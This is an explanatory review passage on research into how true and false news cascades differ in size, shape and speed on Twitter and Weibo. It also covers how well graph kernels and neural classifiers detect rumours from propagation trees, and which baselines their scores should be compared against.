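3. Do this for every true cascade, and leave out any cascade without a match.
4. Compare depth, breadth and the other measures between the two matched sets.

If each false cascade could be used only once, matching in the example above would leave 70 pairs of cascades of size 2, nine pairs of size 10 and one pair of size 500. The average depth would then be the same in both sets.

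The result was nearly as clear with the real data. In slides for a talk, *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul reports that false news cascades grow larger, but that true and false cascades of the same size do not differ significantly. The earlier findings about depth and breadth correctly described the whole collection but added little to the finding about size.

Juul and Ugander applied the same method to Twitter cascades of videos, images, news and petitions collected by Goel and colleagues, who had found that petitions spread more deeply and virally than the rest. Here the differences remained after matching, which shows that the method can detect a difference in shape when there is one.

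The result for true and false news is still less informative about large cascades than about small ones. About three quarters of the true cascades are a single tweet. A tree of one or two posts can have only one shape, and a tree of three can only be a star or a chain, so if all the matched pairs go into one comparison, most of them cannot differ in shape. A difference confined to cascades of several hundred posts could therefore be hard to detect. No true cascade has more than 1,649 users, so the largest false ones cannot be compared with true ones of the same size.

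The rule that Vosoughi and colleagues used to reconstruct the trees favours direct links to the original post. This flattens the trees and may have hidden differences between true and false messages that a complete record would reveal.

### Infectiousness and the shape of a tree

Juul and Ugander attribute the larger but same-shaped cascades of false messages to people passing them on at a higher rate. They call this rate infectiousness, by analogy with disease. It can be measured as the average number of new sharers that each sharer brings in, usually written R.

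A branching process is a simple model of how a message spreads. In this model, each person who shares the message tosses a biased coin until it lands tails. Each heads brings in one new sharer, who then does the same. If the probability of heads is p, each person brings in R = p / (1 − p) new sharers on average. If R is below 1, the average cascade has 1 / (1 − R) posts, including the original post.

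If the probability of heads is 1/3 for true messages and 4/9 for false ones, R is 0.5 for true messages and 0.8 for false ones, and the average cascade has two posts for true messages and five for false ones. The two kinds of message differ much more in how often they produce large cascades. A cascade of exactly 50 posts is about 145 times as likely for a false message as for a true one.

The shapes at a given size are nonetheless the same. Consider the two possible trees with three posts:

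- **Star.** The root tosses heads, heads, tails. Each of the two new sharers tosses tails.
- **Chain.** The root tosses heads, tails. The second sharer tosses heads, tails, and the third tosses tails.

The star and the chain each need two heads and three tails, so each has a probability of p²(1 − p)³. Half of all three-post cascades are therefore stars and half are chains, whatever the value of p. The same holds for any size, because a tree with n posts always needs n − 1 heads and n tails. Raising p makes large trees more common, but all shapes of a given size remain equally likely.

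Juul gives the same argument for a standard epidemic model, SIR, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. He also simulated 30,000 cascades for each of two infectiousness values, in both SIR and the independent cascade model. Within each model, changing the infectiousness altered the sizes of the cascades but not their shapes at a given size. However, cascades of the same size differed in shape between models.

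If this explanation is right, true and false rumours on Twitter spread by the same mechanism at different rates, while petitions and videos spread by different mechanisms. For instance, a popular account might broadcast a video to a large audience, while supporters pass a petition on one by one. The mathematical result is exact only in an idealised network where anyone can pass the message to anyone else. On a real platform, some users have a hundred followers and others have millions, so a more infectious message has more chances to reach a large account that broadcasts it. The theory matches the Twitter data, which makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

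Ugander told Stanford News, in *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), that his finding with Juul meant restraining highly connected accounts or flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally. He preferred measures that make people less likely to share falsehoods, such as prompting them to consider accuracy before sharing.

### Evidence of a difference in shape on Weibo

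The main evidence against the size explanation comes from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Fake news propagate differently from real news even at early stages*. They compared 1,701 false and 492 true messages on Weibo, each with more than 200 posts, using three measures:

- **Layer ratio** is the number of users two steps from the root divided by the number one step away. If 400 people repost a message directly and 100 repost it from them, the ratio is 0.25.
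- **Characteristic distance** summarises how far apart pairs of users are in the tree, much as structural virality does.
- **Heterogeneity** compares the tree with a star of the same size. Their score, h, is low when the tree is nearly a star and high when no single account dominates.

Characteristic distance, layer ratio and heterogeneity were all higher for false messages. The characteristic distance was 4.26 for false messages and 2.59 for true ones. The differences in layer ratio and heterogeneity were already visible five hours after the first repost.

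Size cannot easily explain this. Zhao and colleagues found similar size distributions for true and false messages, and little correlation between size and characteristic distance. Their totals work out to an average of roughly 570 users per false tree and 710 per true one, so the false trees were more spread out despite being somewhat smaller. Researchers also have less need to guess the links on Weibo than on Twitter.

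The labels are a more serious problem. Weibo had checked the false messages and found them fabricated, but the true ones came from accounts that Zhao and colleagues considered reliable. Of the 492 true messages, 441 came from official accounts, such as government agencies and newspapers. An official account with a large following will tend to produce a star, whatever it posts. An ordinary user with few followers needs somebody else to spread the message further, which adds layers. In the widely shared false trees, the original poster usually did not have the most direct reposts.

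Zhao and colleagues anticipated this objection. They looked separately at the 51 true messages from non-official accounts, then at 2,000 more, and found patterns similar to those of the official messages. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because an unofficial account can still have many followers, and the additional messages came from accounts chosen for their reliability. A stronger test would compare true and false messages from accounts with equal numbers of followers.

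Zhao and colleagues also found the difference on Japanese Twitter, in 27 false and 28 true topics from the week of the 2011 earthquake. They collected tweets by keyword, linked the accounts named in them, and kept the largest connected part of each network, so the data are closer to diffusion networks than to cascades. Most of the true tweets again came from official accounts. The result is weak support for a difference between individual cascades, because it covers so few topics and these networks differ so much from cascades.

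*Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) reports higher structural virality for false news on Weibo too, with a K-S statistic of about 0.159. Its examples illustrate the overlap between true and false messages, which means that virality alone can't show whether a message is false. One true message with 630 users and one false message with 600 both had a virality of about 2, as nearly pure broadcasts do. Another true message, with only 102 users, had a virality of 7.1, while a false one with 997 had 7.7.

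### A difference that changes sign with size

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation*, also found differences on Weibo, but one of them reversed as trees grew. The trees in their dataset, Weibo22, contain both reposts and comments. They described each tree by its eigenvalues, which are numbers calculated from a table of which posts are connected.

The main finding requires only the largest eigenvalue. Every post in a tree can be given a positive score so that, for every post, the neighbours' scores add up to the same multiple of the post's own score. That multiple is the largest eigenvalue. In a star of five posts, the centre can have a score of 2 and the four outer posts a score of 1 each. The outer scores add up to 4, twice the centre's score, and each outer post's only neighbour is the centre, whose score is twice the outer post's. The largest eigenvalue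 is therefore 2, compared with about 1.73 for a chain of five posts.

The gap grows quickly with size. A star of 101 posts has a largest eigenvalue of 10, while a chain's stays below 2 however long it gets. A high value therefore means that at least one post has many direct responses.

Cai and Zafarani sorted the trees by number of posts and compared the average eigenvalues of true and false news within each range. False news had the higher average among small trees, which suggests stronger hubs, but true news had the higher average among large trees. Whether false news appears to rely more on hubs therefore depends on the mix of tree sizes in the collection. Cai and Zafarani warn against concluding, without accounting for size, that fake news spreads more broadly.

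Two other eigenvalues differed more consistently between true and false news. One tends to be higher in compact trees, where posts are close together, and was usually higher for true news. The other tends to be lower when a tree divides easily into separate clusters, and was often lower for false news. Both results fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that false messages on Weibo spread through longer, less centralised paths.

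These are average differences between overlapping groups, and most Weibo22 trees are nearly star-shaped. The trees also mix comments with reposts, whereas Juul and Ugander compared cascades made only of retweets. A long exchange of comments under a false message could lengthen its tree even if nobody shared the message further.

A smaller study from Chile, *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), fits the Twitter pattern better. It compared trees of replies to true, false and imprecise content during the country's 2019 protests and the COVID-19 pandemic. The difference in size between true and false content was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01), while the differences in depth (p ≈ 0.08) and breadth (p ≈ 0.06) narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold. True content tended to have shallower trees, but the study didn't match trees on size, so this may only reflect the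 difference in size.

The studies provide stronger evidence that true and false messages differ in cascade size on Twitter than that they differ in cascade shape on any platform. Among retweet cascades of equal size, the differences in depth, breadth and structural virality mostly disappear. On Weibo, false messages still seem to have cascades with longer distances and a weaker centre after controlling for size, but researchers have not ruled out that the accounts behind the messages explain this. There is no consistent difference in breadth on either platform after controlling for size.

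### Differences in speed, audience and reaction

The claim that false news spreads faster must also account for cascade size. The largest true cascade in the Twitter data had 1,649 users, so any true cascade that reached 1,500 was close to its final size, while many false cascades that reached 1,500 grew much larger. Cascades usually slow down towards the end, so one that is still growing will look faster than one that is nearly finished. Orozco Camacho reports that speed was among the properties whose differences largely disappeared after true and false cascades were matched by size.

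Other studies measure speed differently and get results that seem contradictory. In the Chilean data, false content took two hours to reach a size that true content reached in six. Sharma and colleagues found longer average gaps between posts in false cascades than in true ones. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that the average false cascade on Twitter lasted about 150 hours from first to last post, compared with 72 hours for the average true one. These findings are compatible if false messages often spread quickly at first and then continue to attract occasional shares for days, because the late shares would increase the average gap.

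Stories can also come back after they seem to die out. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, counted the separate peaks of activity for 123 stories, using about two million tweets. Stories that fact-checkers rated as partly true tended to return more often than those rated clearly true or clearly false. Falsehood had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant when considered without ambiguity. Together, ambiguity and falsehood explained only a small part of the variation in how often stories returned. The sample included 92 false stories, 22 true and nine mixed, so the estimate for ambiguous stories depends on few cases.

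Vosoughi and colleagues found that users who spread false rumours had fewer followers, followed fewer people, tweeted less and had joined Twitter more recently than users who spread true ones. These differences should have favoured true rumours. After accounting for such characteristics of the original poster, the researchers estimated that the odds of a retweet were 70% higher for false rumours than for true and mixed rumours combined. This is close to a 70% higher probability only when retweets are rare.

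Novelty is one possible reason for the difference. Vosoughi and colleagues took about 5,000 users who had retweeted rumours and sampled some 25,000 tweets that had been available to them in the previous 60 days. A program sorted the words into 200 topics and measured how far each rumour departed from those earlier tweets. False rumours were more novel than true ones by all three measures. However, users may not have read all the tweets available to them, and the team do not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

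Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* finds that the false rumours themselves contained more words of disgust, fear and surprise. Replies to false rumours also had 13% more words of disagreement, although such words were rare in both groups. Retweet cascades don't include these replies, so two cascades can have the same shape even when people reacted very differently to the messages.

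## How much can a classifier tell from the shape of the path alone?

Even if false messages spread differently from true ones on average, the difference may be too small to judge a single message by. To test this, researchers have given classifiers only the propagation tree, without text, user names or times. These classifiers do only slightly better than guessing on individual trees. Researchers who reported much higher scores also gave their classifiers facts about the users, or merged many cascades into one network and labelled it by its source.

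The simplest approach is to give the classifier a few measurements of each tree, such as size, depth, maximum breadth and structural virality. However, trees that branch differently can have identical measurements. Cai and Zafarani give an example of two nine-post trees that both have a depth of 3, a maximum breadth of 3 and a structural virality of 2.83, although one is more lopsided. Telling them apart requires a more detailed description, such as a count of the small branching patterns in each tree.

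### The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel

A graph kernel is a function that takes two graphs and returns a number for how similar they are. Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues (2011), in *Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels*, developed theirs from a 1968 test by Weisfeiler and Lehman for whether two graphs have the same structure. They tried it on chemical compounds and proteins, but it works on any graph whose nodes have tags. For propagation trees, the procedure is:

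1. Give each post a starting tag, such as the number of direct shares it received.
2. For each post, list the tags of its neighbours (the post it came from and the posts that came directly from it) in a fixed order, and put the post's own tag in front.
3. Replace each distinct combination with a new tag, using the same replacements in every tree.
4. Count how often each new tag occurs, and keep these counts together with those of the starting tags.

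Steps 2 to 4 make up one round. After one round, a post's tag describes the post and its immediate neighbours. After two rounds, it also describes the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. If cᵢ(T, σ) is the number of times that tag σ occurs in tree T after round i, the similarity of two trees after h rounds is

k(T, T′) = Σᵢ Σ_σ cᵢ(T, σ) × cᵢ(T′, σ)

where i runs from 0 (the starting tags) to h. In other words, for each tag, multiply its count in one tree by its count in the other, then add up the results.

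The computing time for one tree grows in proportion to the number of edges and the number of rounds. Shervashidze and colleagues report that earlier kernels were impractical for large graphs because their computing time grew at least as fast as the cube of the number of nodes.

### One round on a star and a chain

Take the star and the chain of five posts from the start of this subject, and let the starting tag be N if nobody shared the post directly, O if one user did and M if more than one did. In the star, the root has the tag M and the four shares have N. In the chain, the first four posts have O and the last has N. One round gives these new tags:

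| Post | Own tag | Neighbours' tags | New tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, root | M | N, N, N, N | A |
| Star, each of the four shares | N | M | B |
| Chain, post 1 | O | O | C |
| Chain, posts 2 and 3 | O | O, O | D |
| Chain, post 4 | O | N, O | E |
| Chain, post 5 | N | O | F |

The counts for each tree are:

| Tree | N | O | M | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
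| Star | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The two trees have only the tag N in common, so their similarity is 4 × 1 = 4. The star's similarity to itself is 34, and the chain's is 24. After one round, posts 2 and 3 of the chain still have the same tag. A second round would separate them, because post 2's neighbours have the tags C and D, while post 3's have D and E.

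A classifier can also use the rows of counts directly, without calculating similarities. Each tree then becomes a list of numbers, much as a document can become a list of word counts.

### Twitter cascades with at least 600 posts

Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes (2020), in *A Kernel of Truth*, used this method on the Twitter cascades of Vosoughi and colleagues. They removed times and identities (the data had no text) and focused on cascades with at least 600 posts. They put all cascades of the same rumour in either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a rumour from the training set. They repeated each experiment 100 times and averaged the results.

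Two kinds of starting tag were tried. One was the number of direct retweets a post received within the cascade, which depends only on the cascade's shape. The other was the number of accounts the user followed on Twitter. Both numbers were grouped into a few broad bins on a logarithmic scale, so that no tag could identify a particular user.

They also used two kinds of classifier. Logistic regression adds up the counts with a weight for each, while boosted decision trees combine many short series of yes-or-no questions and can respond to combinations of counts. The F1 scores were:

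| Information given to the classifier | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade with tags for direct retweets | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Cascade with tags for accounts followed | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The best score without any information was 0.16. Classifiers that used 32 handcrafted measurements, including size, depth, width and structural virality, scored about the same or worse. This fits Juul and Ugander's finding that true and false cascades of equal size hardly differ in such measurements, since the 600-post minimum had already removed some of the size difference.

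Rosenfeld and colleagues chose a minimum cascade size of 600 after comparing results for minimums between 200 and 800. Lower minimums included many small, uninformative cascades, and higher ones left too few cascades for training. The reported scores may be somewhat optimistic because they come from a setting that suited the method.

### The baseline of 0.16

A program with no information gets its best F1 score by putting every message in the target class. If p is the share of messages that belong to that class, the program's precision is p and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p). A score of 0.16 corresponds to a p of about 8.7%.

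The F1 score of 0.77 must measure how well the classifier picks out true rumours, which are the minority in these data. If false rumours were the target, a program that called every rumour false would already score about 0.95.

Suppose that 87 of 1,000 cascades are true and that the classifier's precision and recall are equal. With an F1 score of 0.27, it finds about 23 of the 87 true cascades and labels about 64 false ones as true. With a score of 0.77, it finds about 67 and labels about 20 false ones as true.

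Rosenfeld and colleagues do not give the exact share of true cascades (p) among those with 600 or more posts, so it is unclear whether shape alone beats guessing. Among their 5,066 cascades with at least 25 posts, 14% were true. If the larger cascades had the same share, guessing would score 0.25, as high as logistic regression with shape alone.

The share of true cascades probably falls as cascades get larger. In the counts of Vosoughi and colleagues, true cascades make up 23% of all true and false ones, but 16% of those with at least one retweet. A further drop to about 9% at 600 posts is plausible. But Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the baseline as a random predictor, which could mean that it guessed "true" as often as true cascades occur. The F1 score of such a predictor equals the share of true cascades, so that share would be 16%, and a program that called everything true would score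 0.28, slightly better than either classifier did with shape alone.

### What the user tags contribute

The jump to 0.77 came from adding the number of accounts that each user followed. Even with no rounds of the kernel, the boosted decision trees scored 0.68 using only the number of users in each bin. Two rounds, which add information about who retweeted whom, raised the score to 0.77.

The logistic regression score hardly changed with the number of rounds. When Rosenfeld and colleagues limited this kind of classifier to a few counts, it often used counts of the starting tags. The counts it used also differed greatly from one random split to the next, so the researchers could not identify particular branching patterns as signs of truth or falsehood.

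The tags are informative because users who spread false rumours followed fewer accounts. Vosoughi and colleagues found a K-S statistic of 0.136 for this difference, about the same as for the difference in cascade size. The difference is too small to help judge one user, but it can add up over hundreds. Suppose that 30% of the people who spread true rumours follow more than 1,000 accounts, compared with 20% of those who spread false ones. In a cascade of 600 users, the expected number of such people is 180 if the rumour is true and 120 if it is false, and chance variation is usually only about 10 either way. Users in a real cascade are not independent, as many belong to the same circles, so the counts for true and false rumours would overlap more than this.

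The same popular account may also have started cascades about several rumours. Its followers would produce similar tag counts each time, and splitting the data by rumour would not keep those cascades apart. Rosenfeld and colleagues could not check this because they had no user identifiers.

The number of accounts a user follows describes the user rather than the path, even when it is classed as part of the network's topology because it comes from the follower network. A classifier can benefit from it without any information about the path. The path itself is also uncertain, because Vosoughi and colleagues had to infer who retweeted whom.

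Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method would be hard to fool because a person can reword a message or open a new account, but can't easily control how hundreds of other people share the message. The researchers did not test this, and someone who runs many automated accounts could choose how many others each account follows.

### Shortening the cascades

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested how early the difference appears by removing all posts made more than a certain time after the original tweet. They also wanted to check that the classifier wasn't responding to news of a fact-check, which would change how people shared the rumour.

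Using only the posts from the first hour, 17% of the total, the kernel classifiers beat every handcrafted baseline that used the whole cascade, though those baselines were no better than guessing. The boosted decision trees reached 89% of their full score, or about 0.69, using the first 24 hours, which contained 57% of the posts. With 72 hours, they reached 92%, or about 0.71. Late reactions to a fact-check are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

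This test includes only cascades that eventually reached 600 posts, so it is not a realistic test of early detection. An hour after a tweet appears, nobody knows whether its cascade will grow that large.

In a second test, Rosenfeld and colleagues removed all posts beyond a certain distance from the root. The largest improvement came from adding the posts two steps away, which are retweets of retweets. Deeper levels helped the boosted decision trees further but made little difference to logistic regression. The researchers take this as evidence that complex patterns matter. However, each additional level also adds users and their tags, so some of the improvement could come from having more users to count. Repeating the test with no rounds of the kernel would show how much.

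### Lower scores from smaller cascades

*Detecting False Rumors from Retweet Dynamics on Social Media* (Naumzik and Feuerriegel, 2022) reports much lower scores on the same Twitter data, even though its classifier had more information. The classifier used the depth and timing of each retweet, the topic and emotional wording of the rumour, and several facts about each user, including the number of accounts followed.

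Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen message of the target class a higher score than a randomly chosen message of the other class. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.69. Standard classifiers that used summaries of each cascade, such as its size, depth, structural virality and average number of accounts followed, had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64.

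The best model's F1 score was 0.30. Naumzik and Feuerriegel say that false rumours were the target class, but their reported precision of 20% fits only the smaller class, which made up about 11% of their test set. True rumours are the smaller class in the original data. If true rumours were also the target here, a program that flagged everything would score about 0.2, only about 0.1 below their model.

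The most likely reason for the difference from 0.77 is that the cascades were small, averaging about 60 posts. With so few users, small differences between the people who spread true and false rumours do not average out. The train-test split is unlikely to be the cause. Training cascades were picked at random, so cascades of the same rumour could be in both sets, which should have made the task easier.

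### Networks of everyone who shared a link

Pierri and colleagues report some of the highest scores from structure alone, but for the different task of classifying articles by source. They collected Twitter networks for 12,753 news articles from early 2019, each with at least 50 tweets. Mainstream US outlets published 6,978 of the articles, and the other 5,775 came from websites known for misleading content. The "misleading" class therefore includes satire, clickbait and highly partisan news that may be factually correct.

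Each network contains all users who tweeted a link to the article. An edge joins two users if one retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to the other. The classifiers used seven measures of each network:

- the number of separate pieces (weakly connected components)
- the number of users in the largest piece
- the diameter of that piece, which is the distance between the two users farthest apart in it
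- the number of groups in which every user can reach every other by following the direction of the edges (strongly connected components), where a user outside any larger group counts as a group of one
- the number of users in the largest such group
- the average clustering coefficient, or how often two contacts of the same user are also in contact with each other
- the main k-core number, which is the largest k for which some group exists where everyone has at least k contacts within the group.

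Pierri and colleagues expected networks of different sizes to have different properties, so they also trained separate classifiers for three size bands. Some classifiers used logistic regression, and others gave each network the most common label among the ten most similar networks in the training set.

| Users in the network | Mainstream articles | Misleading articles | F1, logistic regression | F1, ten nearest |
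|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 4,177 | 2,640 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 to 999 | 2,605 | 2,900 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 or more | 196 | 235 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| All | 6,978 | 5,775 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. The scores for the largest networks come from test sets of only about 43 networks each.

Most of the seven measures do not reflect the shape of a single cascade. A tree of n users is always one piece of n users, with n groups of one user each, no clustering and a k-core number of 1. Only the diameter can differ between two trees of the same size, and even the diameter is the same for stars built from raw Twitter data. The classifiers of Pierri and colleagues therefore relied mainly on how many cascades an article had and how the users in them were connected.

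The number of separate cascades and the amount of contact between sharers both depend on who reads a website. The mainstream articles had about 57 cascades each and the misleading ones about 36, which Pierri and colleagues attribute to the larger audiences of traditional outlets. Users who shared misleading articles were also more often in contact with each other, but a close-knit political community could produce the same pattern when it shares a true story. The classifier might therefore label an accurate article from a small website as misleading. Pierri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such articles.

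The researchers tested whether the classifier was recognising political leanings. About 73% of the misleading articles came from right-leaning sites, and about 66% of the mainstream ones came from left-leaning outlets. Classifiers trained only on left-leaning or only on right-leaning sites still did much better than chance on the full collection. Leaving out Breitbart and PoliticusUSA, the two most prolific misleading sites, made little difference. Political leanings and these two sites are therefore unlikely to account for the whole result.

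They also collected the two classes with different tools and over different periods. When they limited both to the same three weeks, the results were similar, but the tools still differed. Such differences can be a problem because classifiers can learn to recognise where a cascade came from. *Contrastive Cascade Graph Learning for Classifying Real and Synthetic Information Diffusion Patterns* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify the source dataset of a cascade from its structure and timing.

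### Individual trees from Weibo and Twitter

Cai and Zafarani tested classifiers on individual trees from Weibo22 and Twitter16, using only the trees' structure. Weibo22 has 1,514 false rumours and 1,247 non-rumours. Their version of Twitter16 has 766 trees, spread fairly evenly over four classes. They used logistic regression with two sets of inputs, one of handcrafted measurements such as depth and number of leaves (posts that nobody responded to), and one calculated from each tree's eigenvalues. They also tried a graph neural network, a model that combines information from neighbouring posts.

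| Method | Accuracy, Weibo22 | Accuracy, Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, as measured | 47.9% | 23.0% |
| Always choosing the largest class (calculated from the counts) | 54.8% | 26.8% |
| Graph neural network with random node features | 48.9% | 27.4% |
| Handcrafted measurements | 59.7% | 33.0% |
| Eigenvalue-based measurements | 59.4% | 33.6% |

Comparing the results with random guessing makes them look better than they are, because always choosing the largest class is equally simple and more accurate. The best classifier labelled about 133 more of the 2,761 Weibo trees correctly than this baseline did, and about 52 more of the 766 Twitter trees, which is a real but small improvement. The eigenvalues can distinguish trees that standard measurements cannot, like the two with nine posts, but this did not noticeably improve accuracy.

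Cai and Zafarani also left out one group of eigenvalue-based measurements at a time. They conclude that distance and the ease of diffusion matter more on Weibo, and branching and size more on Twitter. The Twitter part of this conclusion has little support, because leaving out either branching or size reduced accuracy from 33.55% to 33.16%, a difference of three trees.

Many of these trees have little shape for a classifier to learn from. Half of the Twitter trees have 14 posts or fewer, and half of the Weibo trees have 20 or fewer. *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep* (2025) reports from a survey of rumour datasets that most trees are wide rather than deep, contrary to what many classifier designers had assumed. If most true and false messages have small, nearly star-shaped trees, many of them can't be told apart by structure alone, even when it is described perfectly.

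### Editing a tree to make it look false

To find out what their classifier had learned, Cai and Zafarani edited trees and recorded how its estimates changed. Each edit moved one leaf to a new parent, so the number of posts stayed the same. In one version, a program tried every possible move, kept the one that most increased the estimated probability of "fake", and repeated this until the increase became negligible.

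One tree went from a depth of 2 to a depth of 5 and became more lopsided, with a long branch on one side. But one move made the tree deeper and lowered the estimated probability, and the next raised it again by moving a post from the first level to the second. Starting from the same tree and aiming for "real" instead produced a more balanced tree with a smaller maximum breadth.

In another version, the program changed one property step by step, regardless of the classifier's estimate. As a tree became broader, the probability of "fake" fluctuated, rose over several steps and then dropped sharply at the end. When the program increased the structural virality of the same tree, the classifier's estimate tended to shift toward "real". This is the opposite of what one would expect from the studies that found higher virality for false news on Weibo.

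The experiments show how the classifier responds to combinations of properties, which a list of average differences cannot show. They are weaker evidence about real messages, because they cover only a few trees and the classifier is wrong roughly 40% of the time on Weibo22.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Study and input | Labels | Graphs | Score | Without information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
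| Rosenfeld and colleagues, shape only | True or false, from fact-checkers | Single cascades, at least 600 posts | F1 0.25–0.27 | 0.16, possibly higher |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, counts of accounts followed | As above | As above, without edges | F1 0.68 | As above |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, shape and accounts followed | As above | As above | F1 0.77 | As above |
| Pierri and colleagues | Source labels | Merged cascades, at least 50 tweets | AUROC 0.75–0.93 | 0.5 |
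| Cai and Zafarani, Weibo22 | False rumour or non-rumour | Single trees, median 20 posts | Accuracy about 60% | 55% |
| Cai and Zafarani, Twitter16 | Four classes | Single trees, median 14 posts | Accuracy about 34% | 27% |

The scores use different measures, so only comparisons within a study can isolate a cause. In the clearest comparison, which used the same cascades and the same kind of classifier, changing the user tags from retweets received to accounts followed raised the F1 score from 0.27 to 0.77. Size also matters. With the labels unchanged, the scores of Pierri and colleagues rose with every size band. The effect of the labels is harder to measure because none of these studies tried both source labels and fact-checkers' verdicts on the same networks. Source labels probably make the task easier, because a website's regular audience is similar from one article to the next.

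A larger cascade gives a classifier more data, but a difference in size between the classes can be mistaken for a difference in shape. *Early Diffusion Signals for Predicting Reach and Veracity* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, controls for size by comparing cascades after the same number of messages, from 10 to 180. It also removes the part of the shape measurements that early volume can predict. On FibVID, a dataset of rumour cascades, the best baseline model had an AUROC of only about 0.59 for telling true from false, even after 180 messages. Adding more measurements of shape and timing did not consistently improve this result. Early spread was much better at predicting a message's eventual reach, explaining up to 89% of the variation between cascades.

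## How do classifiers combine the path with text, users and timing?

Classifiers that use text, user data or timing along with the tree have much higher reported scores than classifiers limited to the tree's shape. On the four classes of Twitter16, Cai and Zafarani's shape-only classifiers were right about a third of the time, while models that also used text had reached 73% accuracy by 2017 and 88% by 2020. Most of a model's information may come from the words or the users, so a high score does not show that the model needs the links between posts.

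All these models combine node features, either along the tree or in order of time. They differ in what the features describe and how the models combine them.

### Comparing trees along with their text

The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel counts exact matches between tags. This works for broad categories such as "more than one share", but two replies rarely consist of exactly the same words. In 2017, Ma and colleagues therefore developed a tree kernel that allows partial matches, adapting a method for comparing the grammar of sentences. The similarity of two posts i and j is

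f(i, j) = e^(−t) × (α × E + (1 − α) × J)

Here, t is the difference between the two posts' delays after their roots. E compares the users, such as by follower count and verification status, J compares the words, and α sets the balance between users and words. J is the number of single words and word pairs that the posts share, divided by the number that occur in either. "This is false" and "this is not true" share two words and one pair, out of nine different words and pairs, so J is 3/9, or 0.33. If α is 0 and the delays are equal, the similarity is also 0.33. If the delays differ by one unit of time, it falls to 0.12.

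Ma and colleagues included the delay because the same words can mean different things at different stages. A question soon after the original post may point to a false rumour, while the same question much later may mean that the rumour is still unverified. The printed formula for E seems to contain an error, because it defines E as the distance between two users' attributes, so users who differ more would count as more similar.

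To compare two trees, the kernel follows these steps:

1. For each post in either tree, find the most similar post in the other tree.
2. If either post in a pair has no responses, use f as the pair's score.
3. Otherwise, match their responses in order (first with first, second with second), score each match in the same way, and multiply f by (1 + score) for every match.
4. Add up the scores of all the pairs.

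If two posts have a similarity of 0.5, and their two matched responses score 0.4 and 0.2, the pair's score is 0.5 × 1.4 × 1.2 = 0.84. Similar posts count for more when similar discussions follow them. An extended version also compares the posts on the path from each root to the matched posts. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then labels each tree by its similarity to the trees in the training set.

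Ma and colleagues used 10% of the trees for tuning and tested the kernel on the rest with three-fold cross-validation:

| Input | Accuracy, Twitter15 | Accuracy, Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| All words in the tree, without links | 54.8% | 58.5% |
| Kernel with text and timing | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| The same, with the path from the root | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| The same, with user data as well | 75.0% | 73.2% |

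User data added about five points on Twitter15 and three on Twitter16. A neural network that processed the posts in time order, without any links, scored 64.6% and 63.3%, almost as high as the kernel with text and timing, so the jump from the first row to the second need not come from the links.

### Reading a conversation upwards or downwards

A kernel has to compare each new tree with all the training trees, and it can't develop its own features from the text. Ma, Gao and Wong (2018), in *Rumor Detection on Twitter with Tree-structured Recursive Neural Networks*, replaced it with a network that calculates a hidden state for each post, a list of 100 numbers that represents the post in its context. They removed the retweets, so their trees are conversation trees. The network has two versions:

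- **Bottom-up.** The calculation starts with the posts that nobody answered. Each post's state combines its own words with the sum of its replies' states, and the root's state finally represents the whole tree.
- **Top-down.** The calculation starts at the root. Each post's state combines its own words with the state of the post it answers. To represent the whole tree, the network takes the highest value of each of the 100 numbers among the posts that nobody answered.

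At each post, a gate controls how much earlier information the network keeps. The new state is (1 − z) × m + z × c, where m is the state that arrives from the replies or the parent post, c is a candidate state that includes the post's own words, and z is a number between 0 and 1. If m is 0.8, c is 0.2 and z is 0.25, the new state is 0.65. During training, the network learns how to set z from the text and the incoming state.

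The links matter because people usually respond to the post directly above theirs rather than to the root. Researchers call a reply's position (support, denial, questioning or plain comment) its stance. Suppose Ana posts a claim. Ben answers that it is wrong, Cara answers Ana with "I agree", and Dev answers Ben with "I agree". A program that only counts words finds two agreements and one denial, yet two of the three repliers reject Ana's claim. The links show that Dev is agreeing with Ben, not Ana. If support counts as +1 and denial as −1, Dev's stance towards the claim is the product along the path, (+1) × (−1) = −1. The recursive networks process each reply together with its parent or its own replies, so they can learn similar patterns without having this rule built in.

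Ma and colleagues suggest that people tend to agree with someone who denies a false rumour, and to question or contradict someone who denies a true one. If so, a classifier can use the replies to a denial as well as the denial itself. They illustrate this with one false and one true rumour, but do not measure how common the pattern is. Explicit signs of doubt are fairly rare. Search phrases such as "not true" and "really?" matched only about a fifth of the tweets in the two datasets, and a classifier based on those phrases was 41% accurate.

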